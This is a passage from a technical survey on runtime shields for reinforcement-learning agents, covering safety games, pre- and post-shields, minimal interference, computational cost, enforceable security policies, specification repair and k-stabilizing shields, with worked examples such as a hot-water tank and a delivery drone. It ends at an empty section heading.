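# Runtime shields and rule-enforcement layers over learned reinforcement-learning policies

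## What is a shield around a learned policy?

A shield is a program that stands between a reinforcement-learning agent and its environment and blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which the agent, also a program, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers developed shields because reinforcement learning by itself gives no assurance that an agent will keep to a rule, either while it learns or afterwards. Engineers compute a shield in advance from a formal rule that defines what counts as unsafe and a model of the agent's environment.

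The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its example. The drone has to carry a package to a target cell over a town divided into a grid, where some cells hold buildings. At each step it can fly north, east, south or west, but a southwest wind sometimes carries it off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and ends up in 5B, which is a building, with probability 1 − p.

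This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. The drone might receive a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a very small penalty for every move. A policy is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts without knowing any of the transition probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions crash the drone into a wall.

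### Penalties, constraints and blocking

A designer can shape the reward to punish collisions more heavily, but may not know how large the penalty must be. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a delivery, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each move. A short route between two buildings carries a 2% risk of collision, while a detour carries no risk but takes ten more moves. Ignoring discounting and the moves common to both routes, the short route is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average and the detour 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so the best policy takes the short route. The detour becomes better only if the collision penalty exceeds 4. That threshold depends on the wind, the length of the detour and the other rewards, and the designer may know none of these well. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent with a collision penalty and no shield learned to take the shortest and narrowest path between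 the buildings.

Penalties do have some theory behind them. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that in a deterministic system, where each action has one fixed outcome, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is still possible, and that any larger penalty does so too. They concede that one often cannot compute the smallest sufficient value. For environments with chance in them, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a threshold. The reward for entering an unsafe state should lie below

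min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy, and C measures how much a change of policy alters the chance of ending safely. The optimal policy then makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible, which in a windy town may still be above zero. Calculating D and C exactly takes knowledge that a learning agent lacks, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. Simply choosing a huge number has a cost of its own: in their grid-world test, large penalties slowed learning and small ones produced unsafe policies.

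These results concern the optimal policy, which an agent in training does not have yet. The agent learns that collisions are bad by experiencing them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent on a slippery grid next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

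Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate cost, for example 1 for each collision. The agent then maximises its expected return subject to a limit on expected total cost, J_c(π) ≤ d, where π is the policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats this constrained MDP as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. The designer doesn't have to weigh collisions against deliveries, but the limit applies only to the average cost, so a drone that crashes on one flight in a hundred still satisfies it when d = 0.01.

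Nor does the limit reliably hold during training. The common Lagrangian methods subtract a multiple λ of the cost from the reward, and raise λ whenever the measured cost exceeds d, so it takes violations to produce the correction. Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known algorithm from 2017, restricts each update so that the cost stays close to the limit, with a proven bound on the excess. That bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², however, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it can be too loose to rule out much. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran this algorithm and a Lagrangian one on a simulated robot among obstacles, with the cost limit set to zero, and both kept fairly high failure rates. (They were comparing them with their own method, on a task they had made harder by ending each run at the first collision.)

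Some rules must hold at every step, not just on average. Too much torque, for example, can wreck a robot's joint the first time. Kushwaha and colleagues report that many methods enforce such rules with a mechanism outside the learning algorithm. This enforcement layer checks the policy's actions at run time and can block or replace them. A shield is an enforcement layer that engineers compute from a formal specification and a model of the environment. It can give a much stronger guarantee than a penalty or a cost limit, because if the model is right, the rule holds in every run, from the first step of training onwards. Where some risk is unavoidable, shields use a probability threshold and give a weaker guarantee.

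A shield requires a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call this the main downside of their method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), but argue that it is unavoidable. If the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, preventing the forbidden ones requires some prior knowledge of that dependence.

### Rules that a machine can check

A shield needs a precisely defined rule, which for our purposes is either a safety property or a liveness property. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in some finite stretch of behaviour. For example, if a drone must never hit a building, nothing it does after a collision can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as the drone reaching its destination, with no deadline. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate this rule, because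 the drone may still arrive later.

"The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, though everyday usage might not call it one, because after 30 minutes it is settled whether the drone met the deadline. A drone that never takes off violates this property, so the software newsletter Computer Things' remark that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties is true of plain prohibitions but not of deadlines. Shields typically enforce safety properties. Liveness is harder to enforce because a shield that steps in to make the required event happen may always have stepped in too early.

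Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", X "at the next step", F "eventually" and U "until". One of the examples in Alshiekh and colleagues is a controller for a hot-water tank, which sets the inflow valve once a second. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is

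G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

In words, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

Standard algorithms turn such a formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when they break the rule. The valve rule needs only a few states. When an open valve closes, the automaton moves to a first waiting state. Another second of "closed" moves it to a second waiting state, and one more allows the valve to open again. If "open" arrives in either waiting state, the automaton enters the error state. The automaton does not refer to the policy or to the energy that the policy is trained to save. A labelling function produces the events by turning raw observations, such as sensor readings, into the symbols used in the rule.

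The automaton alone detects a breach only as it occurs, which is too late for a car that must brake long before it reaches a cliff edge. A shield therefore combines the automaton with an abstraction, a coarse model that must include everything the real environment can do that matters to the rule. The shield can then exclude an action because of where it might lead several steps later.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

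A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of actions permitted in the current state, and the agent picks one. For example, a drone with a building to its east might receive only "north" and "west". A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passing it through unchanged if it is safe and replacing it if it is not. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

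A pre-shield leaves the final choice of action to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, because the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the designer has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, or the agent can submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

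Alshiekh and colleagues advise against removing a post-shield after training, because the agent may not have learned to avoid the actions the shield corrected. Penalising the agent for every correction discourages unsafe actions, but some may remain in the final policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives the same warning about safety filters, which control engineers use to keep a physical system within a safe set while altering each command as little as possible.

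A shield of either kind should also satisfy minimal interference, which means it should block an action only when safety under the model requires it. Without this condition, the problem would often be trivial. For example, a shield could prevent the drone from flying into buildings by keeping it on the ground.

### Where the idea came from

The principle of minimal interference predates shields. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) models a controlled system, such as a manufacturing cell, as a source of event sequences. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them but not others. Disabling every event it can would often meet the specification trivially, so the goal is to find the "maximally permissive" supervisor, which meets the specification while allowing the most behaviour. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*,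 Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that an anonymous reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the paper was accepted only by the third journal.

The word "shield" in this sense comes from work on hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses designs too complex to verify completely. Its example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may take account of sensors, pedestrians, neighbouring lights and the weather, but only three rules are critical: the two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. A small circuit attached to the controller's output can enforce these rules whatever the controller does, so engineers need to certify only that circuit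 or the procedure that generates it.

Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a learning agent instead of a fixed design. This was a natural step, since nobody can verify beforehand a policy that keeps changing. Könighofer and colleagues credit the first shield for reinforcement learning to a different 2017 article, whose lead author also co-wrote the Alshiekh paper, and note that Fulton and Platzer independently arrived at a related design based on a theorem prover. Applications began with computer games and have more recently reached robotics and autonomous driving, but everyday use has lagged behind the theory. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer found that few reinforcement learning practitioners had adopted shields, which they attributed to a lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to write the model.

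The case for shields rests on two claims. The first is that engineers can guarantee a rule without understanding the policy. They compute the shield from the specification and the abstraction alone, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the policy is a lookup table or a large neural network, or on how well it performs. It does depend on the abstraction and the labelling function representing the world accurately. The second claim is that the agent can still learn freely within the rule. If the shield removes only what safety requires, the agent should still be able to find the best of the remaining policies, though this depends on what it learns when the shield overrides it and on how many harmless actions a cautious model rules out.

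## How is a shield computed from a rule and a model?

A program computes a shield before training begins by treating the agent and its environment as opponents in a game. The rule determines which positions lose the game for the agent, and the model determines which moves the environment can make. The program finds every position from which the agent can ensure it never loses. The shield is a table that lists, for each of those positions, the actions that keep the agent within this set. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this construction for learning agents and give a hot-water tank example that is small enough to work through by hand.

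### From rule and model to a game

The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The three-second rule for the inflow valve applies to both opening and closing. The safety automaton for the whole rule has six states besides the error state. Three represent a valve that has been open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and the other three represent a valve that has been closed for those times. Every second, the automaton reads the valve action and a label for the water level. It enters the error state if the valve switches too soon, or if the level is below 1 litre or above 99.

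The abstraction is also an automaton that reads the same pairs of actions and labels. It accepts every sequence that the real environment can produce and may also accept some that never happen, which only makes the shield more restrictive.

The abstraction needs much less detail than a full simulation of the tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. It flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second in either case. So in one second the level rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with it closed. The abstraction divides the tank into 100 bands of one litre each and records which bands can follow which. It leaves out the heater, even though the agent's task is to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

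Each position in the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 positions. An error state and a "paradise" state, from which the agent always wins, bring the total to 602.

The two players take turns. Alshiekh and colleagues begin each round with the environment's move, and the later review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* begins with the agent's, but in both versions the agent wins if play never reaches the error state. The environment can make any move that the abstraction allows, and the game ignores how likely each one is. For the delivery drone, the wind becomes an opponent that decides whether a flight north from cell 4A ends in the building. Flying north from there is then unsafe, however rare the gust. (Shields that tolerate a set level of risk keep the probabilities and use a different calculation.)

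### Working backwards from the error state

The agent has to avoid the error state and also every state from which the environment can force it there. The solver finds these dangerous states by working backwards. With the agent moving first, it starts from a set D₀ that contains only the error state, and then repeats

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {g : for every action a, some response of the environment leads from g into Dᵢ}

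From any state in Dᵢ the environment can force an error within i steps, a standard result that *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) recalls. The set only ever grows and the game is finite, so at some point a round adds nothing. This is the fixed point, and the states left outside the set form the winning region W. In each state g of W, the permitted actions are

permitted(g) = {a : every response of the environment to a leads from g into W}

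A pre-shield gives the agent this set, and a post-shield takes its replacement actions from it.

At the bottom of the tank, the backward pass takes two rounds. The first round finds two dangerous states, in which the level is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds. They are dangerous because the valve has to stay closed for another second, in which a litre may drain away. The second round adds the state with 2 to 3 litres and a valve that has been closed for one second, because a second later the tank may be in one of the first two states. Then the pass stops. With 3 to 4 litres and a valve that is free to close, closing it could lead to a dangerous state, but the agent can leave it open. This state is therefore safe, and only the action "close" is forbidden there.

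The two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report follow from the same reasoning. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds, so the level may rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. Starting from 93 litres, it could reach 99, the highest level the automaton accepts, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Once the valve closes, the level may fall by 3 × 1 = 3 litres before the valve can open again. Starting from 4 litres, it could drop to 1, the lowest acceptable level, so the shield blocks closing below 4. Keeping the current setting for one more second can add 2 litres or remove 1, which gives the remaining limits in the table.

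| Valve | Water level | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed less than three seconds ago | any level in W | keep the setting |
| Closed for three seconds or more | below 2 litres | open |
| Closed for three seconds or more | 2 to 93 litres | open or stay closed |
| Closed for three seconds or more | above 93 litres | stay closed |
| Open for three seconds or more | below 4 litres | stay open |
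| Open for three seconds or more | 4 to 97 litres | close or stay open |
| Open for three seconds or more | above 97 litres | close |

The lower limit restricts only when the valve can close, so the water can still fall below 4 litres while the valve is shut. If it falls below 2 litres, the shield forces the valve open and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

The table also shows that this shield needs a memory, because a reading of 50 litres does not indicate how long ago the valve moved. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield for a plain prohibition, such as "never enter these cells", needs no memory if the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

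If the winning region is empty, no shield exists. Suppose a tank has the same flows but a maximum acceptable level of 6 litres. The tank must already hold at least 1 litre when the valve opens, and opening it could add 6 more, so the agent can never safely open it. But if the valve stays closed, the tank may run dry. The designer has to relax the rule or change the equipment, perhaps by fitting a valve that can switch more often.

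### Why the rule holds

The correctness proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The run starts in W. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the solver would have marked the state as dangerous, so the agent always has a move. Every permitted action keeps the run in W, whatever the environment does next. W does not contain the error state, so the run never reaches it. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for any agent, trained or not.

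The shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction accepting everything the environment does. It also establishes only that the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the rule, and those labels describe sensor readings. If the level sensor sticks at 50 litres, the constant reading is consistent with the abstraction whether the valve is closed (outflow may be 0) or open (inflow and outflow may both be 1). The shield would keep permitting a closed valve while the real tank emptied, and no reading would contradict the model.

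The readings must also be current. In a real vehicle they arrive late, so a shield has to allow for every state the system may have reached since the last reading. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended the safety game to delayed observations and tested the resulting shields in a driving simulator.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues have to show that every block was necessary. They construct another environment that is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, but in which every response the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield blocked an action, the environment could have forced a violation after it. Because the rule is a safety property, that violation would occur after finitely many steps, and a finite series of allowed responses has a positive probability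 in the constructed environment. Permitting the action there would therefore have created a risk of violation that no later choice by the agent could remove.

In such an environment, the tank's level might be equally likely to hold steady or drop by one band in each second that the valve is closed. Closing the valve with 3 to 4 litres left would then run the tank dry with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. A shield computed only from the abstraction cannot exclude this environment.

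The proof depends on the rule being a safety property and on treating any positive chance of a violation as unacceptable. The result is also relative to the abstraction, so the shield is minimal only given the information in the model. If the outflow of the real tank never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it. The choice of labels can also rule out actions that the written rule allows. At 93.5 litres, opening the valve can bring the level to 99.5 at most, which satisfies the rule that the level stay below 100. But the automaton treats everything above 99 as an overflow, so the shield blocks the action.

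### When the world departs from the model

The game moves to the paradise state when the environment does something the abstraction rules out, such as lowering the level by 10 litres in one second. This counts as a win for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues reason that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. If impossible moves counted as losses, the environment could win from any position by making one, and the agent would have no winning region.

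Once the game enters paradise, it never leaves, and every action is permitted there. Suppose the tank springs a leak and the level falls by two bands in one second. From then on, a shield built exactly to the definition lets every action through to the running system. The agent may close the valve at 1 litre or switch it every second, even though the leak doesn't affect how fast the valve wears out.

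Gaps in the model have a similar effect. If the modeller forgets to describe what happens after some action in some state, every outcome of that action lies outside the abstraction and counts as a win, so the solver marks the action as safe.

Bloem and Ehlers, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, had already described the general problem with other colleagues in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). That paper examines systems synthesised to satisfy "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Once an assumption is broken, this statement is true whatever the system does afterwards. Their example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When one plane too many arrives, the system may stop serving any planes and still meet its specification, although it could have asked the extra plane to wait.

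Weakening the assumptions to fix this can make a shield impossible. In the tank example, the inflow with the valve open may be as low as 1 litre per second. If the designer allows for an outflow of 1.1, the tank can drain even with the valve fully open, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Bloem and colleagues also review other methods. Some tolerate a limited number of broken assumptions between periods when the assumptions hold, while others try to keep the damage proportional to the violation. They judged that every approach available in 2014 fell short of at least one of their goals.

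However, reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction was wrong, so an engineer can connect that state to an alarm or a fixed fallback such as braking or landing. This catches only the departures from the abstraction that show up in the labels, and the stuck sensor would not trigger it.

### The cost of solving the game

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) notes that the game can be solved in time linear in the number of edges in the graph. For each state, a solver can keep a count of the actions it has not yet found to be dangerous. When it marks a state as dangerous, it looks at the moves leading there and lowers the counts they affect. A state whose count reaches zero is then marked as dangerous too. The solver never has to process an edge twice. On an ordinary desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less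 than a second and one for a small Pac-Man-like maze in less than seven seconds.

Computing a shield becomes difficult for larger systems because the graph grows very fast. Three tanks like this one on a shared supply pipe would have about 600³, or 216 million, combined positions, and five would have nearly 80 trillion.

The first way to keep the model small is to leave out everything that doesn't affect whether the rule is broken. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) shielded an agent that plays Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze and must avoid the ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. For one maze, leaving them out reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

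That was still far too many to solve at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead. This let them ignore distant ghosts and check each situation separately in a model of roughly a million states. They also calculated the risk from each ghost on its own and combined the results. The largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 such checks and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

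This is the work behind the statement in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that current methods can handle billions of states. That figure is a fair measure of the environment, but the shield's guarantee is weaker than the tank's because it limits a probability over ten steps, whereas the tank's winning region covers all time. In the largest maze, the agent won no games during training, with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. Treating the ghosts separately may add to the problem, because each calculation assumes the best escape from one ghost and can underestimate the danger of two approaching from opposite ends of a corridor.

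Games grow even faster when the shield has access to only part of the state. The shield must then track the set of states the system might be in, and n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that conventional methods often fail beyond about 10,000 states in this setting, and that dividing the problem into parts and composing their shields raised the limit by two orders of magnitude.

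Continuous quantities such as speed or temperature have infinitely many values, so the designer has to divide them into cells, as with the bands of the tank. For the tank, simple arithmetic shows which band can follow which. This is harder for more complicated dynamics, and *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that estimates the transitions between cells by running simulations from points in each one. This makes the process fully automatic, but a finite number of simulations can miss a possible outcome, and the correctness proof depends on including every one. Finer cells give a more precise shield but a larger table, which the tool compresses into a decision tree. According to *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012), a solver can find the game's winning states in polynomial time, but finding the most compact strategy is NP-hard, which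 means that no efficient method for it is known.

### Several agents

When one shield protects several agents, the number of joint positions and joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten drones on a grid of 100 cells have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint positions, and with four actions each they have about a million joint actions at every step. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to working with teams of robots.

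A central shield also has to observe every agent and communicate with all of them at each step. For agents to act independently, each needs a local shield, but splitting the central shield is difficult. Suppose two drones are on either side of a gap that only one can pass through at a time. A central shield permits three of the four joint actions: both wait, only the left drone goes, or only the right drone goes. The simplest way to split this shield is to let each drone take any action that appears for it in some permitted joint action. Since "go" appears for each drone, both may go at once and collide. A safe split has to forbid one of the drones from going, even when the other is waiting.

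*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses both problems. One existing method adds actions to the local lists only as long as every resulting combination stays safe, so the local shields are generally stricter than the central one. Another puts the agents in order and lets each local shield rely on promises that other agents' shields enforce. For example, if the right-hand drone promises to enter the gap only in even-numbered seconds, the left-hand one can safely use the odd ones. The 2026 paper automates finding suitable promises by searching for sets of local rules that together imply the shared rule.

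*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems, so no algorithm will work in every case.

### Tools

Until recently, using a shield with a learning agent took a good deal of programming. Tempest, a shield-synthesis program from Graz University of Technology, ran from the command line and produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their own training code. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, an extension that works inside the Python libraries most reinforcement-learning researchers use. The user supplies a model, a rule and a risk threshold. TempestPy calculates the risk of each action in each state once, before training, and then masks or replaces actions whose risk exceeds the threshold.

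The extension also covers games that involve both chance and an opponent. Earlier versions of Tempest had no sound algorithms for such games, so the risk they computed was not guaranteed to be correct. With a hostile opponent and a threshold of zero, the result is the same kind of shield as the tank's.

The user still has to write the model, in a specialised modelling language, and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. An error in either undermines the guarantee. For one family of grid worlds, the accompanying MiniGridSafe library instead generates the model directly from the environment, so the two match by construction. The model also has to be small because TempestPy stores every state individually, a limitation that Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states with a single formula.

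## Which kinds of rule can a runtime layer enforce?

Solving a safety game produces a shield for a safety property, but people also want agents to follow other kinds of rule. A drone should eventually deliver its package, for example, and traffic law has exceptions. Computer security researchers worked out much of the relevant theory before anyone shielded a learning agent, because firewalls and operating systems also enforce rules on programs that nobody has verified.

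### Monitors that can only halt a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. For example, a two-state automaton can enforce the policy that a program must not send messages after reading a file. Reading a file moves the automaton to its second state, and if the program then tries to send a message, the mechanism terminates it.

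Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or could have done instead. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only policies that meet three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. If a run breaks the policy, every continuation must break it too, because the program might stop before a later step could correct the violation. And any run that breaks the policy must do so after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

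Access control meets the conditions, since a forbidden operation is a violation whatever happens before or after it. A ban on leaking information fails them because whether a secret value influences a public one depends on what the public value would have been in other runs, which can't be determined from a single run. An availability rule meets them only if it sets a deadline, such as "nobody waits more than ten minutes for the printer".

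Even so, a monitor cannot enforce the ten-minute rule by halting the program, because the person at the printer would still be waiting. Schneider notes that the converse of the result does not hold, since some safety properties have no such monitor. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, and their version also covers rules about time. According to the presentation *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the theory also assumes that the monitor gains control at every event relevant to the policy, can block that event, and is secure against tampering.

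A shield replaces an unsafe action instead of halting the agent, but Schneider did not consider this a material difference. The shield's model of the environment matters more, because Schneider's analysis excludes mechanisms with information about possible futures and leaves open how much enforcement power that information adds.

### Monitors that can withhold and insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already obeys the rule unchanged or outputs an equivalent one.

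Suppose a shopping program must eventually pay whenever it takes goods. This is a liveness property, since a payment can always come later. A monitor that halts the program after "take" would cut off runs in which the program was going to pay. A more powerful monitor can withhold "take" until the program tries to pay, and then release both actions in order. If the program never pays, it never receives the goods, and the output still satisfies the rule.

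Ligatti and colleagues showed how to build such monitors, which they call edit automata, for any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. The shopping program's run, for example, is valid again after each payment. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The proof allows the monitor to withhold actions and release them later, and it assumes that the program keeps running in the meantime.

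That second assumption is a problem for controllers. Bloem and colleagues rejected both halting and editing for their hardware shields because a circuit needs an output at every time step. The shield therefore has to correct errors immediately, without adding or removing steps. Similarly, a drone's shield cannot hold back "fly north" for a minute to check whether the rest of the flight makes it acceptable.

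### Why liveness is hard, and some remedies

Without the option of waiting, the shield has to decide when to take over, and any moment it picks may be too early. If it takes over after an hour and flies the drone to its destination, the agent might have arrived by itself a minute later. But if the shield never takes over, the drone may circle forever.

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues did this for several common rule patterns. For "p eventually happens" with a limit of 256 steps, the automaton had 259 states and their tool built a shield in 33 seconds. But for a more complicated pattern, raising the limit from 12 steps to 16 increased the time from 5.4 seconds to 377. The designer also has to justify the deadline, which the original rule didn't contain.

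A shield can also keep the goal reachable and leave the rest to the agent. For example, it might stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this ensures liveness only under an assumption about the agent, such as that it follows an ε-greedy strategy, taking a random action with small probability ε. Such an agent eventually tries every action the shield permits. But many designers turn off random exploration after training, and the policy might then stay within reach of its goal without ever getting there.

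The same review mentions a third approach, which assigns one penalty to violating the property and another to interfering, so that the shield can weigh waiting longer against taking over. This determines when to intervene, but the designer has to choose both penalties, which is much like choosing the size of a collision penalty.

### Repairing a specification when its assumptions fail

Whether a goal stays reachable depends on what the environment can do, so shields for liveness need explicit assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a fragment of linear temporal logic called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1) to express them. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Both sides can contain starting conditions,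 rules for each step, and goals of the form GF p, meaning that p holds infinitely often. Synthesis from GR(1) takes polynomial time, whereas synthesis from full linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

Georgescu and colleagues' shield permits an action if it obeys the step-by-step rules and leaves the agent still able to meet the goals. They state that this keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it.

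One test case is a pump that drains a mine. There are two guarantees:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must run after high water is detected and must be off after methane is detected, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the original shield has no valid action.

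A separate program checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they admit what has just happened. A synthesis tool then tests whether the guarantees are still realizable, meaning that some controller could meet them whatever the environment does within the new assumptions. If they are not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the assumption about methane goes, and the first guarantee becomes

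G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The system then computes a new shield. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and allows everything the old one did. But logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to relax. Dropping the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict, and the repair reflects a judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

They also added the liveness goal that high water always clears eventually. This goal is unrealizable if methane can persist forever, so they had to assume that two consecutive methane-free steps occur infinitely often. No finite observation can refute that assumption, so the checker can only warn that no such pair of steps has appeared for a long time.

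In the mine experiment, a fixed shield enforced both guarantees where possible and let the agent's action through where they conflicted. It met the rules throughout training but failed in every test run once methane and high water could occur together. The repairing shield succeeded in all of those test runs, with an average reward of −765, compared with −1,018 for a fixed controller built from the repaired specification.

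The second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. During testing, oxygen began to fall twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repaired shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every run, but the repair had removed two of the goals for reaching divers, and the success rate counted only the oxygen rule. These results are good evidence that repair can preserve a chosen safety property. They are weaker evidence that it preserves liveness, because the repair makes the specification realizable partly by removing goals.

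### Returning control after a correction

A shield that leaves the controller in charge may have to correct it repeatedly, because the controller may continue as if its original output had taken effect. Bloem and colleagues therefore introduced k-stabilizing shields. When only a correction can prevent a violation, such a shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, including the current one. If the controller makes another mistake during that period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer tries to keep deviations small.

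In the traffic light example, suppose the farm road has a green light and a faulty controller switches straight to green for the highway, skipping the phase in which both are red. The shield outputs red for both instead. At the next step the controller again outputs green for the highway, which is now allowed, so the shield passes it through after correcting only one step. If the shield had kept the farm road green instead, it would have needed a second correction.

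The shield also has to infer what the controller's correct output would have been. If the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads, the correct output could have been green for the farm road only or red for both. The shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out, and it counts a second mistake only if an output fits neither. Bloem and colleagues call this "innocent until proved guilty". Tracking sets of states this way makes synthesis time exponential in the size of the rule's automaton.

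Some realizable specifications have no k-stabilizing shield for any finite k. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two outputs, o₁ and o₂. The controller may either keep o₁ on and o₂ off forever, or keep o₁ off forever. This is easy to satisfy, for instance by never switching o₁ on. But suppose a controller starts with both outputs on. The shield has two options:

- It can switch o₂ off, which commits the system to the first behaviour. The controller may then keep o₁ off from the next step onwards, and the shield has to override it forever.
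- It can switch o₁ off, which commits the system to the second behaviour. The controller may then keep o₁ on and o₂ off, and again the shield has to override it forever.

A single mistake therefore makes the shield intervene permanently. An ordinary shield can still enforce the rule, but it cannot guarantee that it will return control. Unlike a fixed circuit that receives no feedback, a learned policy that observes the correction might adapt to the shield's choice.

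### Rules that change at run time

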